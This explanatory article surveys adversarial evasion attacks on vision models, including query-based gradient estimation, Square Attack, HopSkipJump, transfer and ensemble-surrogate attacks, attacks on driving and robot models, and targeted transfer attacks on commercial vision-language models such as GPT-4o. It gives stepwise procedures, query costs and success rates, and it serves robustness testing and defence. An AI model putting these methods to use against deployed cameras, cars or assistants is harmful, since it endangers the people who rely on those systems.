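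Keeping a model's details secret can also force an attacker to send it more queries. The OWASP AI Exchange roughly estimates that evasion takes thousands of queries if the attacker knows nothing about the model, and about a tenth as many with full knowledge. It estimates that a transfer attack needs no queries to the target, so limiting queries does not stop every attacker who lacks the weights.

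The objection is therefore right about forecasts. A landlord should not use the white-box success rate to estimate how often strangers will get in, because it is likely to be too high. But white-box testing shows how much protection remains if the weights leak. That matters because a company cannot take back a copied file, and a camera may stay by the door for ten years. As with the toaster patch, one person with the weights can also design a pattern for many others to use.

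Testers should not limit the attacker's computing time. Athalye and colleagues point out that a model does not become more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. None of the attacks that Carlini and Wagner tried in 2016 took more than a few minutes per image.

Developers can run both kinds of test and compare the results. The difference shows roughly how much they rely on secrecy, and so how much they should spend on protecting the weights.

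### From a white-box result to a product

A successful white-box attack is firm evidence that the model is vulnerable, because anyone who feeds the same pixel values to the same model will get the same wrong answer, unless the model makes random choices. If an attack within a given perturbation limit leaves 40% of the test pictures correctly classified, the model's robust accuracy on those pictures at that limit is at most 40%. It may well be lower, because a better attack could succeed on more of them. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model is robust. Showing that no perturbation within the limit works requires a mathematical proof, which is harder to obtain than an attack.

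Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so a robust accuracy of 40% does not mean that six in ten attackers will succeed. An attacker who can try several images needs only one that works, while another may be unable to change pixels at all.

The result also applies to only one version of the product. If the maker retrains the model, adversarial examples made for the old version become transfer attacks on the new one. The results for the separately trained copy in the table suggest that fewer of these examples would work, but many still would. Retraining is therefore not a reliable fix, and if the new weights leak too, the attacker can use them to make new examples.

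White-box access does not give the attacker control over the scene. If perturbations of up to 8/255 reduce the door camera's accuracy to zero, an attacker who has the weights and can upload a photograph has a good chance of getting in. The result does not show whether a visitor wearing printed glasses could do the same.

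## Black-box attacks: queries and substitute models

An attacker who lacks a model's weights cannot compute its gradient. The attacker can instead submit images to the model and learn from its outputs, or build an adversarial example on a substitute model and try it on the target. Some of the attacks that need the fewest queries combine both methods.

### What the attacker can see

Black-box attacks differ mainly in what the attacker can observe of the target, according to *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026), which concerns vehicles that share sensor data. For the door camera, three degrees of access look like this:

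| Access | Door camera example | Usual name of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | A test page shows "stranger 0.67, resident 0.24, nobody 0.09" for each picture | Score-based |
| Top label only | The door opens or stays shut | Label-only or decision-based |
| No queries | The stranger cannot practise and gets one attempt | Transfer |

Many commercial services return more than a label but less than the full list of class scores. In 2018, Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels pictures, gave scores for only the top few classes, and those scores did not add up to 1 (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*). The names for types of attack also vary. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) counts transfer attacks as decision-based, although a transfer attack can work without any answer from the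 target.

An attacker with partial knowledge falls between the white-box and black-box cases, knowing something like the architecture or the training data but not the weights. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, this attacker can build a closer surrogate or make a query attack more efficient. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tests a realistic case, in which an attacker has a copy of a car's driving model but the maker has since changed the model in a software update. The study built a patch on one model and tried it on two versions of another. All three used ResNet-34, a standard network, to extract visual features, but their later layers differed. The patch reached 100% on one of the study's two success measures, and on the other it roughly matched the result of an attacker who knew the weights. Because the models were so similar, these results are weak evidence of how the patch would do against an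 unrelated model.

### Estimating the gradient from pairs of queries

With full probabilities, an attacker can measure the gradient instead of computing it. The attacker raises one input value slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the two losses:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here h is a small step, and eᵢ is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. In the four-pixel cat picture, pixel 1 is 0.6. The loss is 0.8801 when pixel 1 is raised to 0.61 and 0.8918 when it is lowered to 0.59. The difference divided by 0.02 is −0.59, the same gradient the white-box attacker got from the weights.

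Four pixels need eight queries. A picture for Inception-v3 has 268,203 values, so a single gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack needs many gradients. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this by changing all the values at once in random directions:

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

P is the probability of the class the attacker wants, each uᵢ is a picture of random noise, σ sets the strength of the noise, and n is the number of pairs. Each pair of queries measures how P changes along one random direction, and averaging over the pairs gives a rough estimate of the gradient. The attack used 50 noisy pictures per estimate and passed the result to projected gradient descent.

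This method needs a score for the wanted class, which a service may not show. If the service shows only the top label and its score, the attack starts from a picture of the wanted class and gradually blends in the original, keeping the wanted label on top throughout. If the service shows no score, the attacker makes many copies of the current picture, adds random noise to each, and uses the share that keep the wanted label as a substitute score.

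Ilyas and colleagues tested all three versions on Inception-v3, using photographs from the standard ImageNet collection and randomly chosen wrong classes as targets. The perturbation limit was 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps.

| What the attacker saw | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

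Hiding the score multiplied the number of queries by about 54, mostly because the researchers used 50 noisy copies to work out each substitute score.

Another image service charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries at the time. At that price, an attack using all the probabilities would cost about $28 per picture, and a label-only attack about $6,500. The stranger at the door learns only whether it opened, and so is limited to the label-only attack. At ten seconds per attempt, the 2.7 million attempts would take more than ten months.

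### Skiers labelled as a dog

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision. They started from a photograph of a dog and ended with a picture that looked like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The perturbation limit was 0.1, twice the limit in their other tests. They did not know the full list of classes, and the number of labels the service returned varied from picture to picture.

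The demonstration showed that a targeted attack on a commercial service was possible, but it covered only one image and included no success rate or query count. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) later estimated that the attack took about 170 gradient estimates and 20,000 queries.

### Random squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the gradient altogether. Their attack, which also forms part of AutoAttack, needs the model's scores and works as follows:

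1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour by the full ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and reset the change inside it, again to plus or minus ε for each colour.
3. Submit the picture. Keep the new square if it narrows the gap between the right class and its closest rival, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, until the label changes.

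The first square measures 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture. Squares suit image networks because the early layers combine neighbouring pixels in small square blocks, so a block of equal changes has more effect than the same number of scattered ones. On the network ResNet-50, changing random pixels instead of squares raised the average number of queries from 73 to 339.

The untargeted attack had up to 10,000 queries for each of 1,000 photographs. The averages count successful attacks only.

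| Network | Average queries at ε = 0.05 | Failures | Average queries at ε = 4/255 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 197 | 0.3% | 1,013 | 5.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 0.0% | 652 | 0.3% |
| VGG-16 | 31 | 0.0% | 424 | 0.5% |

The larger limit leaves visible marks. Staying within the smaller limit, where the change is invisible, took the attacker five to fourteen times as many queries. On VGG-16, the median at the larger limit was one query, so the initial stripes were usually enough to fool the model.

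Aiming for a particular wrong class took many more queries. On Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05, the targeted version always succeeded but needed 4,584 queries on average. Its median was 2,859, about a quarter of what Ilyas and colleagues had needed on the same network at the same ε.

### Following the decision boundary

HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen and colleagues, needs only labels. It starts with a picture that the model already gets wrong and makes it look more and more like the original:

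1. Find a starting picture with a wrong label. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes adding random noise to the original until the label changes.
2. Search between this picture and the original for the decision boundary. Each query tests the midpoint and halves the remaining distance.
3. At the boundary, submit many copies with tiny random changes and record which side each one lands on.
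4. Use these answers to estimate the direction that leads deeper into the wrong class, and take a step that way.
5. Search back towards the original for the boundary, and repeat from step 3.

The estimate in step 4 is

ĝ = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

where B is the number of copies, each u_b is a random direction, δ is the tiny step, and φ is +1 if the label is wrong in the way the attacker wants and −1 if it is not. Far from the boundary every copy would get the same label and the average would reveal nothing. At the boundary, a yes-or-no answer is informative because either answer is possible.

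An attacker could start from the picture (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5), which the four-pixel classifier labels "lynx". The search towards the cat picture stops near (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where "cat" and "lynx" tie. There, a tiny change produces "lynx" if it leaves pixel 2 brighter than pixel 1. Over many random changes, the effects of pixels 3 and 4 cancel out, and the average points towards a darker pixel 1 and a brighter pixel 2. This is the most efficient direction, and the attacker can find it without seeing any scores.

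An earlier label-only method, the Boundary Attack, also made random changes along the boundary but discarded those after which the model no longer gave the wrong label. Chen and colleagues use these failed changes too, and report that this significantly reduces the number of queries needed.

Square Attack fixes the size of the change to an image and searches for a version that the model misclassifies. HopSkipJump starts with an image the model already misclassifies and gradually makes it more like the original. An attacker who runs out of queries with HopSkipJump therefore still has an image that fools the model, though perhaps not a person checking it.

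### Why attacks transfer

In a transfer attack, the attacker usually computes the gradient on a surrogate model. The surrogate may be a public model for a similar task, a model the attacker trained, or a copy of the target. The AI Exchange also lists another supplier's closed model as an option. The attacker cannot see that model's weights either, but it may have looser query limits than the target.

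The attack works if both models respond to similar changes. The four-pixel classifier scores "cat" above "lynx" when pixel 1 is brighter than pixel 2. Suppose a surrogate has different weights but also associates a bright pixel 1 with "cat" and a bright pixel 2 with "lynx". The attacker darkens pixel 1 and brightens pixel 2 by 0.11, and both models then output "lynx". If the surrogate instead associates brightness in both pixels with "cat", the attacker darkens both. The attack fails because the gap between the target's two scores stays the same.

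*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) summarises work by Demontis and colleagues, who traced transfer to three factors: the size of the target's gradients, how well they line up with the surrogate's, and how much the surrogate's loss varies. It is less clear why the gradients of separately trained models should line up at all. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that perturbations follow the models' weights, but Liu and colleagues found that this did not hold for networks trained on ImageNet.

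Adversarial examples built on a surrogate model often fail against the target. Liu and colleagues built targeted examples on several networks at once and tried them on the commercial service Clarifai, where only 18% worked. Adversarial training can also make the target respond to different input changes than an ordinary surrogate does. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, for example, kept 86.0% accuracy against examples built on an undefended model.

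An attacker can improve the odds of success by using more surrogates and a few queries. A perturbation that fools many different models is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. The untargeted attack on Google Cloud Vision in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogates and limited perturbations to 12 brightness steps. It changed the top label of 91 out of 100 photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries each.

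That is far below the estimated 20,000 for the skiers, but the goals were very different. Any change to the top label counted as a success, and the service often returns several correct labels for one picture. A switch from "skiing" to "ski" would therefore seem to count, even though both labels are correct.

### One billboard and three driving models

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) asked whether one roadside patch could mislead cars that run different models. They tested Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three vision-language models that recommend driving actions, in the driving simulator CARLA.

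In the first scenario, a car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian is crossing, and the patch is on a bus shelter. The attacker wants the model to recommend accelerating. In the second, the car is driving along a highway at 85 km/h, and the patch is on a billboard. The attacker wants the model to recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier.

The researchers used the random-direction method of Ilyas and colleagues to design a patch for each model without using its weights. They then tested each patch on all three models, with five trials per scenario. The table gives the attack success rate at the crosswalk.

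| Patch designed for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The rates were 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher on the highway. Across both scenarios, patches succeeded 72% to 86% of the time on their own model and 58% to 74% of the time on the others.

The paper's headline transfer rate of 73% to 91% is a patch's success rate on another model divided by its success rate on the model it was made for. For example, 58.3% divided by 76.0% gives 77%. A weak patch that does equally badly on every model would score 100%.

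One of the ratios also doesn't follow the paper's own formula. LeapVAD's patch succeeded 72.1% of the time on OmniDrive and 71.7% on LeapVAD, which gives 1.01, but the paper prints 0.85, the result of dividing by OmniDrive's 84.4% instead. The paper ranks OmniDrive as the model least exposed to other models' patches and attributes this to its image encoder, but the correct ratio raises OmniDrive's average from 0.81 to 0.89, making it the most exposed of the three.

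A more serious gap is that Fernandez and colleagues do not report how often the models recommend an unsafe action without a patch, although they ran trials to measure it. They also did not test an ordinary advertisement in the same place. If a model recommends accelerating in 30% of the frames without a patch, a 60% success rate overstates the patch's effect. The study is therefore only weak evidence of how large the effect is, though it is good evidence that patches keep most of their measured effect when the model changes. Five simulated trials per scenario also cannot show how a printed billboard would affect a real car.

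### Predicting whether an attack will transfer

A developer cannot test every surrogate that an attacker might use, so Klause and Bunzel (2025) checked whether the similarity between models predicts how well attacks transfer between them. Their paper, *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compares 20 image classifiers.

The measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two networks respond to the same pictures. The score is close to 1 if pictures that produce similar activity in one network also do so in the other. The 20 networks were all moderately similar, with scores from 0.32 to 0.57.

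Network size predicted transfer better than similarity alone, which was not a consistent predictor. Examples built on small, simple networks tended to transfer well, and large networks tended to be easier targets. Transferred attacks succeeded 87% of the time on the largest RegNet model and 68% of the time on the small SqueezeNet.

The researchers then trained a decision tree, a model that predicts through a series of simple comparisons, on the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. For black-box attacks, the tree predicted the transfer success rate to within one percentage point in 74% of untargeted cases and 96% of targeted ones. The Carlini-Wagner attacks gave similar results. For white-box attacks as a group, the predictions were this accurate in only about 3% of cases.

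Klause and Bunzel could not explain why the tree did so well on some attacks. They split the data at random, so the same networks probably appeared in both training and testing. The tree may have used the number of layers to identify each network and learned how vulnerable it usually is, which would not help with a new model. The underlying success rates are also odd, because several attacks succeeded 92% to 94% of the time after transfer, while attacks on the network they were built for averaged only 87%.

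Cox and Bunzel turn this work into a testing procedure. They argue that full coverage is infeasible because the adversarial examples that two models share can fill large, connected regions that nobody knows how to map. They advise developers to use at least three surrogates, including one that closely resembles the product's model (CKA of about 0.55 or more) and one that does not (about 0.35 or less). The developer attacks each surrogate, tries the resulting adversarial examples on the product's model, and estimates the overall risk with a regression fitted to the measured success rates.

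The paper contains no experiments to show how accurate the estimates are. The upper threshold is also close to the highest similarity that Klause and Bunzel found between any two networks, which leaves few ready-made surrogates. But the advice to vary the surrogates is sound even if the regression fails. If examples from a very different network fool the door camera, an attacker needs to know little about it, whereas keeping the design and weights secret offers more protection if only a near copy works. Either way, an attacker may find a better surrogate, so the highest success rate in the test is a minimum.

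### How many queries an attack takes

The AI Exchange publishes typical query volumes to help developers judge whether limiting queries would stop an attack, but it cites no study for them. The table compares these volumes with counts from the original papers. Most of those papers date from 2018 to 2022, so attackers today may need fewer queries.

| Attack | AI Exchange | Published counts |
|---|---|---|
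| No knowledge of the model | Thousands | With scores: 31 to 1,013 on average if untargeted, 4,584 if targeted (Andriushchenko and colleagues). Targeted with labels only: 2.7 million (Ilyas and colleagues) |
| Full knowledge | About a tenth as many | None needed on the product |
| Adversarial patch | Tens | About 6,000 on the model used to design it (Fernandez and colleagues) |
| Transfer | None on the target | None, or 2.9 on average if the attacker checks the results (*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*) |

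The number of queries a black-box attack needs depends on the attacker's goal and access. Thousands is a reasonable estimate for a targeted attack by someone who sees the model's scores. Many untargeted attacks need fewer, and the label-only attack of 2018 needed far more.

The AI Exchange's estimate of tens of queries for patches is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. Fernandez and colleagues arrive at 6,000 queries from 150 rounds with 40 candidate patches each. They also describe testing every candidate under five variations of the view, which would bring the total to 30,000 if each variation needed its own query. Tens of queries may be enough to try a finished patch in different positions, but the AI Exchange does not say whether its estimate refers to this.

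By definition, a transfer attack requires no queries to the target if the attacker already has a surrogate model. An attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's answers must first query the target to collect them.

An attacker who has the weights has no obvious reason to query the product, so it is unclear what the AI Exchange's figure for full knowledge refers to. If it refers to gradient computations on the attacker's own copy, it doesn't measure the traffic an operator would see.

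An attacker who has a copy of the model may still want to send a few queries to check that the product runs the same version, or to find out how it crops and shrinks pictures. Someone with printed glasses has to learn whether the pattern still works with the real lens and lighting, which can't be determined from the weights.

A white-box attacker may also use a query method on their copy of the model when the gradient is misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ perturbations, but used perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 2.5. Projected gradient descent with 100 random starts reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0%, while Square Attack, which does not use gradients, reduced it to 2.4%.

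## Untargeted and targeted attacks, and how they combine with white-box access

On Inception-v3, Square Attack needed far more queries to produce a chosen wrong label than to produce any wrong label, even with the same perturbation limit and attacker access.

### Two objectives

The loss can express both goals. For a picture x with the right class y, an untargeted attacker looks for an altered picture x′ that makes the loss on y as large as possible:

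maximise −log p_y(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

A targeted attacker picks a wrong class t and makes the loss on t as small as possible:

minimise −log p_t(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The untargeted attack succeeds if the model's answer is anything but y. The targeted attack succeeds only if the answer is t.

The four-pixel classifier scored its picture 1.1 for "cat", 0.9 for "lynx" and 0.6 for "dog". An untargeted attack using the fast gradient sign method darkens pixel 1 and brightens pixels 2 and 3. A targeted attack toward "dog" moves against the gradient of the loss on "dog", (0.41, 1.09, −0.75, 0), so it darkens pixels 1 and 2 and brightens pixel 3. The two attacks change pixel 2 in opposite directions because brightening it raises the "lynx" score more than any other. With ε = 0.17, the targeted attack produces scores of 0.60 for "dog", 0.59 for "cat" and 0.39 for "lynx".

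An attack can improve its objective and still fail. If the probability of "cat" falls from 0.41 to 0.38, while "lynx" rises from 0.34 to 0.36 and "dog" from 0.25 to 0.26, the loss on "cat" has grown but the model still answers "cat". Success rates are therefore based on the model's answers rather than on the loss.

When a model has only two classes, untargeted and targeted attacks have the same goal. If the classes are "cat" and "dog", their probabilities add up to 1, so any change that raises the loss on "cat" lowers the loss on "dog". This applies to OWASP's cat-and-dog scenario if the model has no other classes.

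### The distance to a wrong answer

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the size of the change. To make class t overtake the right class y, the attacker has to close the gap between their scores. If no value may change by more than ε, the best choice of directions closes the gap by ε times the L1 length of the weight difference, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows of weights. The scores tie at

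ε_t = (z_y − z_t) / ‖w_y − w_t‖₁

| Wrong answer | Score gap | "Cat" weights minus its own | L1 length | Change per pixel at the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx | 0.2 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.100 |
| Dog | 0.5 | (1, 1, −1, 0) | 3 | 0.167 |

An attacker who wants "dog" needs a change of just over 0.167. An attacker who accepts any wrong answer can take the nearest one, "lynx", for just over 0.10:

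ε_untargeted = min ε_t over all t ≠ y

The class with the second-highest score is not always the nearest. If the "dog" weights differed from the "cat" weights by a total of 6 instead of 3, and the "dog" score stayed at 0.6, "dog" would need a change of only 0.083 and would be nearer than "lynx".

For a targeted attack, the formula gives a minimum distance, because t has to outscore every other class as well as y. In this example, "lynx" does not increase this distance, because it scores 0.4 at the point where "dog" and "cat" tie at 0.6. If the limit is on the L2 length of the perturbation, the divisor is the L2 length of the weight difference, and the two distances become 0.14 and 0.29.

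For any model and any distance function, the smallest untargeted change is never larger than the smallest targeted one. Every picture that makes the model answer "dog" also makes it give a wrong answer, so the untargeted attacker can use any picture that works for the targeted attacker, including the one with the smallest change, and some others too.

The argument is about the smallest change that exists, which an attack may not find. DeepFool, an untargeted attack that Carlini and Wagner describe, applies the linear formula to neural networks by treating the network as linear around the current picture. It computes the nearest boundary, steps towards it and repeats. On Inception-v3 its changes had an average L2 length of 0.91. Carlini and Wagner's own attack needed 0.32 for the easiest target and 0.96 for an average one, so DeepFool's untargeted changes were about as large as the stronger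 attack's changes for an average target. A fair comparison of untargeted and targeted attacks has to use the same method for both.

### Easy and hard targets

For each of three image datasets, Carlini and Wagner reported the change needed to reach the easiest wrong class, a random one and the hardest one. Trying every wrong class on ImageNet would have taken too long, so they approximated the easiest and hardest classes by trying 100 random ones. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbation.

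| Pictures | Classes | Easiest target | Average target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet (Inception-v3) | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The hardest target took about twice as much change as the easiest for digits, three times as much for CIFAR-10 and seven times as much for ImageNet. The true range on ImageNet is probably wider, since a sample of 100 classes will usually miss both extremes. The gap may grow partly because of the number of classes, since an attacker with 999 wrong answers available is more likely to find one that needs little change. The networks and image sizes also differed, so the table does not isolate the effect of class count.

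All of these attacks succeeded. For an attacker with the weights and no fixed limit on the change, the choice of target affected only how much the picture had to change. The difference was largest when the attack minimised the number of altered pixels. On ImageNet, that number rose from 48 for the easiest target to 5,200 for the hardest. Among the digits, turning a 7 into a 6 was one of the few attacks that made a change a person could see.

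When the attack minimised the largest change to any value, the ImageNet averages were 0.004, 0.006 and 0.01, or about one, one and a half, and two and a half brightness steps. The paper also states that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel value was enough to produce any label. Flipping that bit changes a value by only one step, so the statement is hard to reconcile with the last figure and fits the easy targets better than the hard ones.

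A weaker attack may fail to produce a chosen class. On the same network, the one-step fast gradient sign method always caused some error, but it produced a random target class for only 2% of pictures and the hardest class for none. The version with many small steps produced the random class for 99% of pictures and the hardest class for 98%. A developer who tested only the one-step attack might conclude that attackers cannot choose the model's errors.

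### Goals for detectors and vision-language models

An object detector can go wrong in more ways than a classifier, because it has to find each object as well as name it.

| Goal | What the attacker changes | Example on a road |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | Lowers the score of every box around it until the detector discards them all | The car does not register a pedestrian |
| Invent an object | Raises the score of a box where there is nothing | The car brakes for a pedestrian who is not there |
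| Mislabel an object | Leaves the box in place and changes its class | The car treats a cyclist as a parked motorbike |

Only mislabelling divides neatly into an untargeted version (any other class) and a targeted one (a chosen class). Hiding an object is closer to a targeted attack, even though the attacker names no class, because the attacker wants one specific outcome, that the detector reports no object. If the detector reports a pedestrian as a cyclist, the attempt to hide the pedestrian has failed. Inventing an object is targeted if the attacker chooses its class and place.

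If any change in a detector's output counted as a success, an attack that moved a bounding box by two pixels would succeed. An attack's success rate against a detector means little unless the study states which error it counted, the minimum confidence score for reporting a box, and how often the detector makes the same error without the attack.

A vision-language model writes free text, so its answer can't be checked against a list of classes, and two correct descriptions of a picture may share no nouns. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) therefore uses a second language model as a judge to define success for both kinds of attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if the judge finds that the descriptions of the altered and original pictures differ in content. A targeted attack succeeds if the description of the altered picture matches a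 second picture the attacker chose.

Their attack uses only the model's image encoder, whose output is called an embedding. If h(x) is the embedding of picture x, the two objectives are

untargeted: maximise the mean squared difference between h(x′) and h(x)

targeted: minimise the mean squared difference between h(x′) and h(x_target)

The untargeted search has to start from a picture with a tiny amount of added noise, because at the original picture the difference and its gradient are both zero, so the search would have no direction to follow. In the four open models tested, the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the weights, so computing gradients through the encoder alone takes much less computation than computing them through the whole model.

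They paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target photographs. The results below are for ε = 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps.

| Model | Any different description | Description of the chosen picture |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

The attacker had the same access and the same perturbation limit in both columns. The models are almost equally weak in the first column but differ by a factor of 20 in the second. Raising the limit to 0.20, which is 51 brightness steps and no longer a subtle change, increased the targeted rate on Qwen to 25.0% but did not improve the attack on Phi.

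The untargeted figures depend heavily on the judge, which may count a description that mentions the meadow as different from one that mentions the dog, even though both are right. To interpret a rate of 93%, a reader would need to know how often the judge marks two descriptions of the same unaltered picture as different.

### Four combinations of access and goal

An attack is white-box or black-box depending on the attacker's access to the model, and untargeted or targeted depending on the attacker's goal. Either kind of access can go with either goal, which gives four combinations.

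Published tests on Inception-v3 cover all four combinations. Carlini and Wagner produced the white-box results by searching for the smallest L2 change. The black-box results come from Square Attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which used the model's scores and could change each pixel value by up to 0.05.

| Combination | What the attacker needs | Main cost | What a success shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
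| White-box, untargeted | The weights and the right answer | Gradient computations | The model has an error within reach | All pictures, with an average change of 0.32 |
| White-box, targeted | The weights and a chosen wrong answer | Gradient computations and a larger change | Someone with the weights can choose the error | All pictures, with an average change of 0.96 |
| Black-box, untargeted | Scores, labels or a surrogate model | Queries, or work on surrogates | An outsider can cause an error | 99.7% of pictures, with 197 queries on average |
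| Black-box, targeted | The same, and a chosen wrong answer | Many more queries, or better surrogates | An outsider can choose the error | All pictures, with 4,584 queries on average |

Switching from an untargeted to a targeted attack tripled the size of the white-box attacker's perturbation and multiplied the black-box attacker's queries by 23. Perturbation size and query count are different quantities, so comparing these ratios does not show which attacker the switch hinders more.

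White-box access and an untargeted goal are in principle the easiest combination, but what the attacker may change can matter more than either the access or the goal. In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) had the weights of several video models and wanted only to turn right answers into wrong ones, so their objective was to lower the probability of the right answer. But they had to do it with a single printable pattern, attached to an object in the scene, that would work in videos they had not used to design it.

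The pattern made models get 41.1% of their previously correct predictions of what a person would do next wrong, and 26.0% of their previously correct answers about what a person was doing, averaged over three models for each task. A plain black patch in the same place caused errors in 4.4% and 6.4% of cases, so the optimised pattern clearly caused most of the errors. It still failed more often than it worked, while digital attacks with the same access and goal succeed almost every time.

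For a robot, a wrong answer naturally means a failed task. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed the surface of a small ball so that robot arms fail when the ball is in the cameras' view. The attack is black-box because it uses only the models' outputs, and untargeted because any task failure counts as success. The researchers estimated each gradient from a pair of simulated runs, much as Ilyas and colleagues did from pairs of queries.

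In simulation, the ball cut average task success by 31.2% to 39.9% for the two models tested. Designing it took about a week on one high-end graphics processor. Making the arm put a cup in a particular wrong place would have been a targeted attack and would probably have required a much longer search.

The published objective appears to contain a sign error. As printed, the method minimises a total that includes the robot's deviation from its normal path and a term that grows when a task fails, which would help the robot. The text describes the failure term as negative, so the minus signs are probably missing only from the formulas.

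### Why a chosen answer transfers less well

Whether an attack is targeted or untargeted matters more in a transfer attack than in any of the tests on Inception-v3. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For each photograph, they hand-picked a target label far from the true one. They built adversarial examples on one network, or on four at once, and tested them on a network they had not used to build them.

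| Examples built on | Untargeted: other network is wrong | Targeted: other network gives the chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 61–95% | 0–4% |
| Four networks | 94–100% | 11–46% |

An attack on the classifier in the four-pixel example can also cause an error in a second classifier, but with a different wrong label. Suppose the second classifier has the same weights for "cat" but uses (1, 1.5, 0, −1) for "lynx" and (1, 0, 1.9, −1) for "dog". It scores the original picture 1.10 for "cat", 0.70 for "lynx" and 1.05 for "dog", so its label is also "cat". The altered picture, which the first classifier labels "lynx", scores 0.99 for "cat", 0.76 for "lynx" and 1.15 for "dog" on the second, which labels it "dog". The attack succeeds against both classifiers if the attacker wanted any error, but only against the first if the attacker wanted "lynx".

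Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. They altered one photograph of an anemone fish step by step in two directions and mapped the label that each network gave at every point. The area with the right label had much the same outline in all five networks, but further out, the wrong labels differed between networks. An untargeted attacker only has to move the image out of the shared area, while a targeted attacker has to reach a point where the networks give the same wrong label. The researchers offer this map of a single photograph as a partial explanation.

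It also suggests why one-step attacks rarely produce the target label. Each map contained at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so an attacker who can move only along one line through the map will usually not reach that label.

The Clarifai test measured both untargeted and targeted success on the same pictures. Of the targeted examples built on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the photograph, but only 18% received labels close to the target. For examples built on one network, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged the labels by eye because Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's.

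The perturbations in these experiments were large enough for a person to see. Their root mean square, a kind of average change per value, was about 23 brightness steps for examples built on one network and 30 for targeted examples built on four. The low targeted rates are more striking because the attackers could make such large changes.

### Targeted transfer to commercial models

Nine years later, targeted transfer had become practical against some of the best-known commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced a method called M-Attack. It replaces the target label with a target picture:

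1. Cut a random section out of the picture under attack and enlarge it to full size.
2. Compute its embedding with three public CLIP image encoders, which serve as surrogates.
3. Adjust the pixels so that the embedding moves closer to that of the target picture, or of a random section of it.
4. Repeat 300 times, changing no value by more than 16 brightness steps.

The random sections spread recognisable details of the target over the picture. Earlier attacks left much vaguer traces, and the commercial models often detected something odd without identifying the target. When those attacks failed against Gemini-2.0, 45% to 76% of its descriptions used vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract". That might be enough for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack needs the model to describe the target.

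Li and colleagues reported a 95% success rate on GPT-4o, without querying it while designing the attack. That rate depends on how they defined success. In their main test, a language model rates how similar GPT-4o's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture are, and any score above 0.3 counts as a success. They also labelled each target picture with keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many appeared in the description of the altered picture. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same tests for an improved version of the attack, M-Attack-V2, on newer models.

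| Attack and model | Similarity score | At least one keyword | Over half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack on GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| M-Attack on Claude 3.5 | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 69% | 50% | 20% |
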